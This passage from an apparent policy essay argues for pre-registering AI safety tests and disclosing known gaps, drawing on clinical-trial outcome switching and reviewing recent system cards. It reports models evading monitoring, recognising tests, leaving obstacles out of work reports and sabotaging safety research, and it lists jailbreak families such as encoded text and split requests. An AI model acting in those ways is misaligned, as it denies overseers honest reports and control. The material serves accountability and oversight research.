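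For *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023), Holst, Haslberger and colleagues downloaded these histories for 1,746 published trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. In 23% of the trials, the primary outcome in the registry had changed after the trial began. The team then compared a random sample of 292 trials with their papers.

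| Primary outcome after the trial began | Trials | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| No change found | 131 | 45% |
| Paper differed from the latest registry entry | 120 | 41% |
| Paper matched the latest entry, but an earlier version differed | 41 | 14% |

Anyone who checked only the latest entry would have missed a quarter of the 161 trials with changes. Only two of the 161 trial reports disclosed a change.

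Many changes were small, such as adding a detail about how to take a measurement, but in 67 trials the investigators added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. Comparing papers with registry entries also required judgement, and reviewers' agreement before discussion was only moderate (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This gives some support to the editors who complained that COMPare had oversimplified a difficult task.

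Drug trials for COVID-19 showed a similar pattern. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* examined 122 trials and recorded 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registry entries, but only nine between the last entry and the resulting paper. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found more disclosure than in Germany, with authors justifying eight of 19 changes.

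The dates also help identify suspicious changes. Florez, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence of Primary End Point Changes*, studied 755 late-stage cancer trials. Investigators had changed the primary outcome after the start in 145 of them (19%), and 102 of those trials' papers did not disclose the change. The registry recorded changes for 120 trials, including 63 with a change after the primary completion date, when the data had already been collected.

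Trials with a changed outcome were also more likely to succeed (61% versus 51%). After adjustment for funding and other features, their odds of success were 1.86 times as high. One would expect this if some investigators chose the outcome after seeing the results. But Florez and colleagues caution that some changes may be clerical errors, and that a justified change could also improve a trial's chances.

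### Somebody has to compare the plan with the report

The five journals had a public guideline and expert editors, and outsiders could find a plan for every trial. Most papers still had undeclared changes from these plans. NEJM said that any interested reader could compare the documents, but nobody was responsible for doing so. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry information in the previous two years.

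Giving reviewers the relevant registry details does not seem to be enough to improve the reporting of outcomes. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, tested this in a randomised trial at 13 journals and concluded that "other approaches are needed".

One such approach is to assign the comparison to one person. In *Discrepancy review*, journals received an extra reviewer to compare the manuscript with its registration, and authors addressed most of the reviewer's comments. This was a feasibility study, so it shows that journals can work this way but not how much switching this would prevent.

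Checking for switched outcomes would be a modest amount of work for a large journal. If each of NEJM's 22 trials had taken the full seven hours, checking them would have taken 154 hours over six weeks, or about 26 hours a week. An editor, who can ask the authors about an apparent discrepancy, would probably need less time than the COMPare team.

Software could reduce the work further. Cummins and colleagues' tool, RegCheck, uses a language model to compare a registration with a paper on each point the user selects, and shows the passages behind each judgement. The developers have not yet formally measured its accuracy, and they tell users to verify its output. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether small open models could identify whether a planned outcome and a reported one were the same. The best model scored 0.75 out of 1 on F1, a measure that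 penalises both misses and false alarms. Three models voting together scored 0.78, and larger models would probably do better.

Under the latest version of the reporting guideline, described in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, authors should say where readers can find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. This should save checkers some searching, but someone still has to compare the reported outcomes with the prespecified ones.

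The checker also needs some power over the report. COMPare found the discrepancies after publication, when it could only ask for corrections, and the journals rejected 35 of its 58 letters. An editor who finds such a discrepancy before publication can refuse to publish until the authors explain it.

### The three missing families

If the developer of the ten-family filter published its test plan but reported results for only seven families, a checker with both documents could spot the three missing families in minutes, without running the filter or knowing any biology. The checker would not learn that the block rate in those families was 60%, but would know to ask for the missing results.

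By COMPare's standard, the developer could leave out a family of prompts if it disclosed the omission and gave the reason. For example, the prompts in a rare language might have been translated so badly that they no longer contained harmful requests. Readers could then decide whether to believe the explanation.

The developer could not easily use the PATHWAY-2 defence, because a filter test usually has no blinding. Whoever runs the prompts sees at once which ones got through. The plan therefore has to be fixed before the first prompt is run, and any later change needs a date and a reason. If the developer quietly edited the plan to list only seven families, it would match the report, and only the dated history would reveal the other three.

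Selective reporting can also make a uniformly weak filter look good. For example, a developer might test a filter on ten families of harmful requests, using 100 independent prompts per family and a pass mark of 95%. If the filter's true block rate is 93% in every family, each family has a 29% chance of passing by luck, so about three will pass on average. If the developer reports only those, readers will see a filter that passed every published test, although its true block rate is below the pass mark in all ten families.

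If a developer planned only to test "a range of attacks", the checker would have nothing to compare. A developer that planned to test seven families of attack and reported all seven would look better than one that planned ten and reported eight, although the second had disclosed more. If developers can write their own lists, checking them will encourage short or vague ones. A disclosure rule would therefore need to set a minimum list of families as well as appoint a checker.

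## Pre-registration in psychology and in AI evaluation

Psychologists who test their own theories can also keep their plans vague or depart from them without saying so. No law requires them to register their studies, but many do, in one of two ways.

In ordinary pre-registration, a researcher uploads a plan to a time-stamped public repository, usually before collecting any data. The researcher can keep the plan private for a while, and nobody has to approve it. The journal decides whether to publish the finished paper after seeing the results.

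In a *Registered Report*, the researcher sends the plan to the journal before running the study. If the reviewers approve the question and methods, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the agreed methods. Any later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

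### Fewer positive results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with papers that had no pre-registration. *Preregistration in practice* summarises their result alongside two similar comparisons.

| Comparison | Positive results with pre-registration | Positive results without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (Registered Reports only) | 44% | 96% |
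| Toth and colleagues (both designs) | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz (both designs) | 64% | 79% |

The rate for papers without pre-registration ranges from 66% to 96%, so the three teams probably sampled papers or counted results differently. Still, the gap is 52 percentage points for Registered Reports alone and only 15 to 18 points when the sample also includes ordinary pre-registration. This difference would be expected if journals' preference for positive results causes much of the problem, because only a Registered Report removes that preference from the decision to publish. However, Schäfer and Schwarz found similar average effect sizes under the two designs (0.18 and 0.22), so the designs may differ less than the table suggests.

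Some of the 52-point gap may reflect which studies become Registered Reports. *Registered Reports* explains that the format's supporters promoted it partly to encourage replications. Replications often fail. In one project that repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of the originals had significant results but only 36 of the replications did. If replications submitted as Registered Reports succeed at that 36% rate, they would have to make up 87% of all Registered Reports for the rest to reach 96%. Replications are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

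Researchers may also choose the format when they expect a negative result, since it guarantees them a publication, but that effect is harder to estimate. Poor quality is a less likely explanation. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports as much more rigorous than 57 standard papers on similar topics, and no less novel.

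A psychologist still gets a publication if a Registered Report shows no effect, but a vendor may lose customers if its filter fails a registered test. The closest commercial equivalent to a Registered Report might be a large buyer agreeing to a test plan in advance and paying for the test whatever the result.

### How often psychologists departed from their plans

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the studies that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors earned the badge by linking to a plan, which nobody reviewed.

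Of the 38 plans, the team set aside four because it could not tell which document was the final plan, and seven because they lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis. It compared the other 27 with the published papers on six points, including the sample size and the rules for excluding participants.

Only two studies followed their plans on every point, and one other disclosed all its departures. The remaining 24 (89%) had at least one departure they did not fully disclose, which is close to the 87% of trials with undeclared changes in the COMPare audit. Undisclosed departures were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion rules (12 studies).

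Many of the departures were probably harmless. One team planned to recruit 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and said so. Authors told Claesen's team that they had made changes at reviewers' request, or had left out details that seemed too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate responses from one internet address. The audit did not measure whether the departures affected the results, and Claesen and colleagues stress that the departures are not evidence of manipulation. The team also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so departures from precise plans were more likely to be counted.

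These were early adopters, and practice may have improved. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies pre-registered between 2017 and 2020, in which 65% had undisclosed departures from their plans, but adherence rose over time.

Standard forms may help, plausibly because a box for the statistical analysis makes people less likely to forget it. Seven of the 38 plans used a template, and none of those seven was among the 11 that the team set aside, though with so few plans this would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Claesen and colleagues also recommend that journal reviewers compare each paper with its plan.

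### What PREP-Eval asks evaluators to file

AI evaluators can change a test and run it again much more cheaply than psychologists can rerun an experiment. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that another run takes seconds and costs pennies. She simulated an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number sways an estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

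*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for planning and pre-registering AI evaluations. It has six phases.

| Phase | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose of the evaluation, the system to test and the criteria for success |
| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses and justifies the methods, and specifies how to analyse the data |
| 3. Project plan | Sets a timeline and resources, then files the plan in a time-stamped repository |
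| 4. Data collection | Runs pilot tests, then the full test, and documents any changes |
| 5. Data analysis | Carries out the planned analysis, estimates the uncertainty and looks into unexpected results |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions, then files a final report that explains every departure from the plan |

The evaluator files twice, once before collecting data and once at the end. The first filing may be private, shared with a trusted third party, or public. A private filing would let a regulator check for missing results, but customers would have to rely on the regulator to do so.

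An evaluator could run a test first and "pre-register" it afterwards. Carro and colleagues argue that feedback on the plan discourages this, because if a reviewer required even a small change, the finished study would no longer match the plan. Feedback is a weaker deterrent for AI tests, which are quick to rerun. Vaccaro's template addresses the problem more directly by asking researchers to disclose which models and how many prompt versions they tried before filing. This depends on their honesty unless someone can inspect the logs.

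Nobody has yet audited how well evaluators follow PREP-Eval. The paper gives six examples, but five apply the protocol retrospectively to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. It leaves setting up a repository of registered evaluations to others. The paper says the protocol is designed mainly for small and medium-sized teams and may not cover everything a large lab does to test a frontier model.

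Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. So at least one major evaluator does not see the paperwork as a serious obstacle.

### An epistemic code for alignment research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a broader code of eight principles for AI safety research, including pre-registration, full reporting of negative results and independent verification. The requirements depend on how people will use the research. Exploratory work mainly has to label its conjectures, while a claim used to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight.

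The code requires researchers to keep an *uncertainty register*, a structured list of a study's assumptions, known unknowns and possible failures, and to update it as evidence comes in. They must also describe the remaining risk and what evidence would prove their claim wrong. This is close to a list of known gaps, but it covers a research claim rather than a product.

Researchers who worry about misuse or trade secrets can withhold some material under a four-level *disclosure ladder*.

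| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: Public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation method, overall results and a summary of the uncertainty register |
| L1: Public with redactions | The same kinds of material without dangerous details, such as how an attack works |
| L2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only |
| L3: Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

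A committee that includes someone independent of the study must approve each restriction and set a date or condition for reviewing it. The members sign a public log entry listing the kinds of material withheld. Without that entry, outsiders could not tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk, but none cited independent verification of its main claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study. Only one met the standard for complete reporting.

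Navaie did all the coding alone. The sample was only ten papers, so a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. Someone may also have verified a claim after the paper came out. Papers scored high on limitations, but they needed only a discussion that went beyond boilerplate. In a separate audit of eight papers, almost none had anything like an uncertainty register. Alignment researchers seem willing to admit limitations, but rarely in a form that lets readers check which failures they tested for.

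### A safety evaluation with a registered plan

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is an AI safety evaluation that followed a public plan. It tested whether models score as well on safety benchmarks inside *scaffolds* as when asked directly. Scaffolds are programs that organise a model's work, for instance by splitting up a question or having a second copy of the model criticise the answer. The main analysis covered 60,112 responses from six models.

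Under the plan, the study would treat a scaffold as equivalent to asking the model directly if their average safety scores were within two percentage points of each other. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant because the sample was so large. Without a registered margin, a researcher could have reported that these scaffolds make models less safe, or chosen a margin afterwards to find them either equivalent or less safe. The third scaffold, which splits up questions, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

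Registration also put failed predictions on record. One of the study's predictions was that scaffolds would not affect scores on a truthfulness benchmark, but splitting up the questions lowered the scores by 19.3 points. Its predictions about biased answers and excessive refusals also failed.

The plan was most useful for scoring. It called for a language model to judge whether responses were refusals, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule instead and got unstable results. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The current version uses the registered method. The plan made the departure visible and provided an alternative chosen before anyone had seen the data, though it did not prevent the departure.

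The paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which have since been resolved. The others include an extra model and an accidental limit on the length of responses. The plan also mistakenly used questions that test factual knowledge about AI to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An addendum added suitable questions, and the original ones were kept as a comparison.

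A registered test can still be a poor measure of safety. When the study changed matched questions from multiple choice to open-ended, which also required different scoring, safety scores changed by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. A registry of AI tests would therefore need to record the question format and scoring method.

### A sample registry entry

A registry entry for the hypothetical ten-family filter might look like this.

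| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date filed | 2 March 2027, one day before testing |
| Version | Biology filter 2.3, default settings, tested without the model's own refusals |
| Claim | The filter blocks at least 95% of requests for help with dangerous biology in every family listed |
| Families to be tested | Plain questions, role-play, fiction, claimed expertise, hypothetical questions, misspelled text, requests hidden in long documents, rare languages, encoded text, requests split into steps |
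| Test and scoring | 500 new prompts per family, one attempt each; a prompt counts as blocked if the filter stops it |
| Failure threshold | The filter fails in a family if more than 5% of prompts get through |
| Families left untested | Images, speech, tasks spread over several accounts |
| Testing before filing | About 60 prompts in four families |
| Results, added 20 March | First seven families: 490 of 500 blocked in each. Rare languages: 252 of 420. Encoded text: 300 of 500. Split requests: 300 of 500 |
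| Deviations, added 20 March | Removed 80 rare-language prompts on 9 March because a translator, who had not seen the results, found that they no longer asked for anything harmful |

The developer fills in everything above the results before testing, so a report that left out the three weak families would contradict the developer's entry.

The threshold is meaningful only if the test uses enough prompts. With 500 independent prompts, a filter whose true block rate is 93% would pass in a given family about 4% of the time, compared with the 29% calculated earlier for 100.

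A reader can also check whether the deviation changes the result. Even if the filter had blocked all 80 discarded prompts, its block rate for rare languages would have been 66%, still far below the threshold.

A buyer can see from the one-line list of untested families not to rely on the filter for images. The developer could publish the whole table and share the prompts only with vetted testers, as level L2 of Navaie's ladder allows.

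### Can red teaming be planned in advance?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Good red teamers adapt to what they see, and their most valuable discoveries are often attacks nobody had thought to list. A fixed plan could stop them from following a promising lead. Carro and colleagues themselves say PREP-Eval is poorly suited to "purely exploratory analyses" and to evaluations on very short timelines.

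Instead of listing the attacks, a plan can specify the version of the system, the testers' skills and access, how many hours they will spend, what counts as a successful attack, and when they will stop. The developer can then report every type of attack that worked and the effort each took. "Four experts found two ways through in 80 hours" is a useful result even if nobody predicted either of them. Registering the plan also prevents the developer from running five red-team exercises and publishing only the one that found least.

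Exploration can show that a gap exists, but it is a bad way to measure its size. Suppose a red teamer tries 20 wordings of an attack ten times each, and every wording really works 20% of the time. There is a 92% chance that at least one wording will appear to work 40% of the time or more, so if the red teamer reports only the most successful one, the gap will probably look at least twice as bad as it is. A developer that wanted to play down the gap could report the least successful wording instead.

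The solution is to explore first and then run a planned test. Once red teamers find that encoded text gets through, the developer can register a test with new prompts and measure the block rate. Carro and colleagues similarly argue that red teaming should estimate risk from the probability and impact of failures, rather than simply find as many failures as possible. Separating the two steps also leaves red teamers free to improvise, because only the second step needs a detailed plan.

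The objection is right in one important case, when a developer finds a gap while exploring and never registers the follow-up test. The registry then contains no sign of the gap. A pre-registration rule cannot prevent this because it applies only to planned tests. Covering such discoveries would require a separate duty to record serious failures when staff find them, whether or not they were running a registered test.

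## What AI developers disclose by choice in their system cards

Developers already publish some of the failures they find, mostly in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, runs to more than 200 pages. Laws in California and the EU now require some of this reporting, but developers still choose most of the tests and write the summary, which is all that many people will read.

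### How three developers report gaps

OpenAI is fairly open about what its jailbreak tests leave out. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers that help protect it in production, so the scores cover only one layer of its safeguards. One test used automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI reported how often the model withstood every attack in a series.

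Another test used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refused more of them than its predecessors did, but the choice of prompts exaggerates the improvement. Suppose two models each fail against 10% of all attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that worked on the first model, that model will refuse none of them and the second will refuse about 90%, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are to be expected. It also took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which helps show whether the model's resistance extends beyond familiar attacks.

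OpenAI also measured resistance to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it. The model's average success rate at resisting these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures became about 18 times rarer, but about two attempts in a thousand still worked.

The same card dropped two older prompt-injection tests. OpenAI explained that recent models had *saturated* them, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish between models. This was proper reporting by the standard of the COMPare audit, since OpenAI declared the change and gave a reason. But if nobody runs the tests, a later decline in scores would go unnoticed. OpenAI could have kept the two tests in an appendix with little effort.

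OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the card, notes that OpenAI reported regressions in jailbreak resistance. OpenAI partly fixed the problem by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

OpenAI listed this among the card's seven headline points, along with three other setbacks. The new models more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. The September card also had seven headline points, but the only setback among them was that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning. OpenAI may have become more candid between the two cards, or it may just have had more bad news to report.

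The summary of Anthropic's September card also discloses a gap in how the model refuses harmful requests, where results were "mixed". The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and performed about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, claude.ai, improved the results in both settings. A business that builds a product on the model may not use those instructions, so its customers could get weaker protection.

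The card has a section on potential blind spots in Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour, which is close to a list of known gaps. It has no similar section for tests that Anthropic has dropped, so readers have to compare successive cards to find them.

Google DeepMind splits its disclosures between documents. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the company's model cards as providing "essential information", including known limitations and mitigation approaches. The company refers readers to separate safety reports for the full test results and mitigation plans. A short card is easier to read, but anyone checking for a missing test has to compare two pairs of documents.

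None of the three companies has to state publicly, before testing, what a bad result would mean. In one of Anthropic's September tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated. That objection would have applied equally to a low score, but Anthropic would have had less reason to raise it.

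In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it, which a registered failure threshold would specify.

### Regressions under a reassuring headline

Most readers can miss a gap even when the system card discloses it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the card Anthropic published in June 2026 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models.

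The most serious regression Simula highlights came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reported in the card. Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula also found that the model handled self-harm risks less well than before. Anthropic disclosed these regressions, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", which Simula calls the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

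The sevenfold increase is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% of tasks would require a very different response from a rise from 10% to 70%. A disclosure rule should require developers to report the rates as well as the ratio, ideally in the summary if they report an improvement there.

Simula's complaint about headlines is partly a matter of judgement, since careful readers can disagree about whether a summary is too positive. A rule could avoid some of that disagreement by requiring every system card to open with a table of the safety measures that got worse. Developers would then have little choice over which regressions to feature, although they would still choose the measures.

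Other findings are easier to check. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, its own evaluation methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing certain details about *contamination*, when a model trains on the questions later used to test it. Even so, Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did, and it found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A company that writes a longer and more candid card gives auditors more to criticise, as the *New England Journal of Medicine* did by publishing detailed trial protocols.

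Simula also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Users affected by a hidden safeguard cannot report its mistakes because they do not know it caused them.

STREAM, a standard published in 2025, specifies what a developer should report about its tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, such as how it built and scored each test and how well human experts do on it. Such a checklist makes omissions easier to spot. But STREAM mainly covers what a model can do, so a developer could follow it closely and still report little about where its filters fail.

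### Testing with the mitigations on and off

Many figures in a system card are hard to interpret without knowing which mitigations were running. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation FAR AI, illustrated this with four models that are long out of date.

The researchers had no access to versions of the models without mitigations, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon, and counted how often each model complied.

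| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Judged only by compliance, o1 looks about as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its knowledge makes it look as dangerous as GPT-4o. It therefore depended more on its mitigations than those two models did, and a jailbreak or theft of the model would have mattered more. Bowen and colleagues stress that this was a demonstration and not a formal safety evaluation. They also assume that harmless questions are a fair measure of dangerous knowledge, which developers do not need to do because they can test the unprotected model directly.

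A more recent case involved a real gap. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release with different safeguards switched on. One of its tests asked the model for help with evading the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Safeguards in place | Share of requests refused |
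|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Model's own refusals only, first version | 2.1% |
| Model's own refusals only, updated version | 100% |
| All production safeguards | 100% |

The first version relied almost entirely on the classifiers to block these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them even with the classifiers off. Tests of only the full system would have missed this change because they would have shown 100% throughout. This matters because attackers may find a way past the classifiers, and developers may turn them off for trusted customers.

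SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio published its account in December. The episode shows that a developer can close a serious gap quickly when an outsider finds it before launch. It reveals less about gaps that stay open, because a company has much less reason to mind the publication of a failure it has already fixed.

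The large developers now do more of this testing than Bowen and colleagues found in 2025. Anthropic, for example, tests both Fable 5.1, which has the stricter safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, and states which one each section covers. The labels can still be confusing, because Anthropic says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards" and in another that its safeguards are more permissive than Fable's. There is also a third, "helpful-only" version. A small table at the front of every card listing which mitigations were on for each test would remove most of the confusion.

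### When the tested system is no longer the one in use

Even a clear and complete card describes a system at only one moment. In August 2026, two months after Fable 5's card came out, Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards, cutting blocked requests by about 85%. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company aimed to reduce false positives and continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

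If nearly all the blocked requests came from students and ordinary researchers, the change may have let through hardly anything dangerous, so it does not follow that 85% of harmful requests now get through. A test of the June safeguards cannot show how many do, because the safeguards are different.

OpenAI reported a change in the other direction for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. This figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's 85%, because a filter can block more when it catches a larger share of attacks, when it blocks more harmless requests by mistake, or when more people attack it. To measure the gap, readers need the share of harmful requests that the filter misses.

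In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards it "deployed with Claude Fable 5". Anthropic had by then used two sets of biological safeguards for Fable 5, and the sentence could refer to either. Version numbers for the safeguards would have shown which set Anthropic meant.

A 2026 study of 13 AI providers found that none gave outsiders a way to match a published safety evaluation to the system users were getting. A customer may know a model's name but not whether the developer has changed the filter, the hidden instructions or the model itself since the evaluation.

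OpenAI and Anthropic have both corrected their system cards after publication. According to its dated change log for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised some health scores within three weeks because of a faulty test set-up, and in the same period updated several alignment tests and added results from the new versions. Anthropic issued a list of corrections two days after publishing the Fable 5 card. One entry in that card, *System Card* (2026), notes that a previous edition had described the "initial version" of Anthropic's safeguards around the development of frontier language models.

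These logs are a good start, and they resemble the version histories in trial registries that let researchers find switched outcomes. But they mostly track changes to the document, so if a developer changes a filter without updating the card, the log won't record the change. A rule requiring a new entry for each significant change to a mitigation would have to define "significant" in advance.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

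A voluntary system also depends on the developer choosing to publish a card. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations (Fortune, 2025), and it had made similar promises to the US government.

Google DeepMind told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later it had still not published one. It had evidently run the tests but delayed telling the public about them. People were using the model during this delay, when information about its weaknesses would have been most useful.

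Google published a card later that month, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and met similar criticism, according to Fortune. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

OpenAI's explanation may have been technically reasonable, since it had more capable models, but it shows how much a voluntary promise depends on the company's own definitions. The Gemini card called the March release "Preview" until a later edition changed this to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental", and Google DeepMind gave the name "Preview" to the May version. If a duty to publish applied only to finished products, a company could delay publication by labelling a released model as unfinished. Clinical trial law had the same difficulty deciding which trials it covered. A rule for AI could avoid much of this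 difficulty by counting the deadline from the day outside customers first get access.

Google's reporting later improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out in the same month as the model and, by the company's own account, contained more essential information than earlier cards. The criticism in April may have helped, although nobody can separate its effect from that of new laws and competition. That criticism depended on a journalist noticing that an earlier card was missing, and journalists are much less likely to notice a late card from a small vendor than one from Google.

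### Why developers withhold detail, and what they have already written down

Developers leave details out of system cards for several reasons. The most serious is the risk of helping attackers. Another is the risk of contamination, where future models train on published test prompts and the test stops being a fair measure. Developers also want to keep rivals from copying their proprietary methods.

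These are good reasons to keep prompts and technical details private, but weaker reasons to withhold the number of prompts, the overall block rate or the fact that nobody tested a whole type of attack. SecureBio's table, for example, shows that one layer of protection had nearly failed but doesn't explain how to get past the others.

Developers sometimes leave out information for the reader's sake. OpenAI removed a model comparison chart from the GPT-6 Astra card "to reduce confusion" after changing how it described the relevant behaviour. It added examples at the same time and recorded the removal in the change log, so this looks like ordinary editing. The same explanation would be harder to accept from a company that kept no log.

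Writing everything down would take staff time, but the largest developers have already done part of the work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most severe risks, calls for an internal *Safeguards Report*. The report describes how serious harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, the limitations of the evidence and the risk that remains. OpenAI's leadership uses it to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Anthropic also writes risk reports, and published its August 2026 report with parts blacked out.

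For a company that follows such a policy, a duty to disclose known gaps would therefore mainly mean sharing an edited version of an existing document, which would take far less work than writing one from scratch. Evasion would also be more awkward, because an investigator could compare the public version with the internal one.

Staff who expect publication may write a blander internal report. An engineer who would tell colleagues that a filter is "hopeless on encoded text" might soften the wording for customers and lawyers, leaving the people who decide on the release less well informed. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring companies to publish only a fixed set of facts from the report, such as block rates and untested attack families, and letting them keep the frank discussion private.

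## What AI laws in US states and the EU require, and the first disputes under them

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules that make frontier developers report on how they manage severe risks. None requires a developer to publish a list of the failures its mitigations do not prevent. The EU comes closest, since developers that sign its code of practice agree to describe the limitations of their mitigations, but they send that description to a regulator.

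The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first of the three state laws to take effect, in January 2026. New York enacted its RAISE Act in 2025, then rewrote it to follow California's law more closely. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies from January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In Europe, the AI Act imposes general duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) spells out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet them.

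### Which companies and which risks

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

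The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act. Signing saves a company work because EU regulators assume that a developer that follows the code also complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

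These definitions leave out most safety vendors. A company that sells a content filter but has never trained a frontier model does not have to report anything under SB 53, even if its filter works badly.

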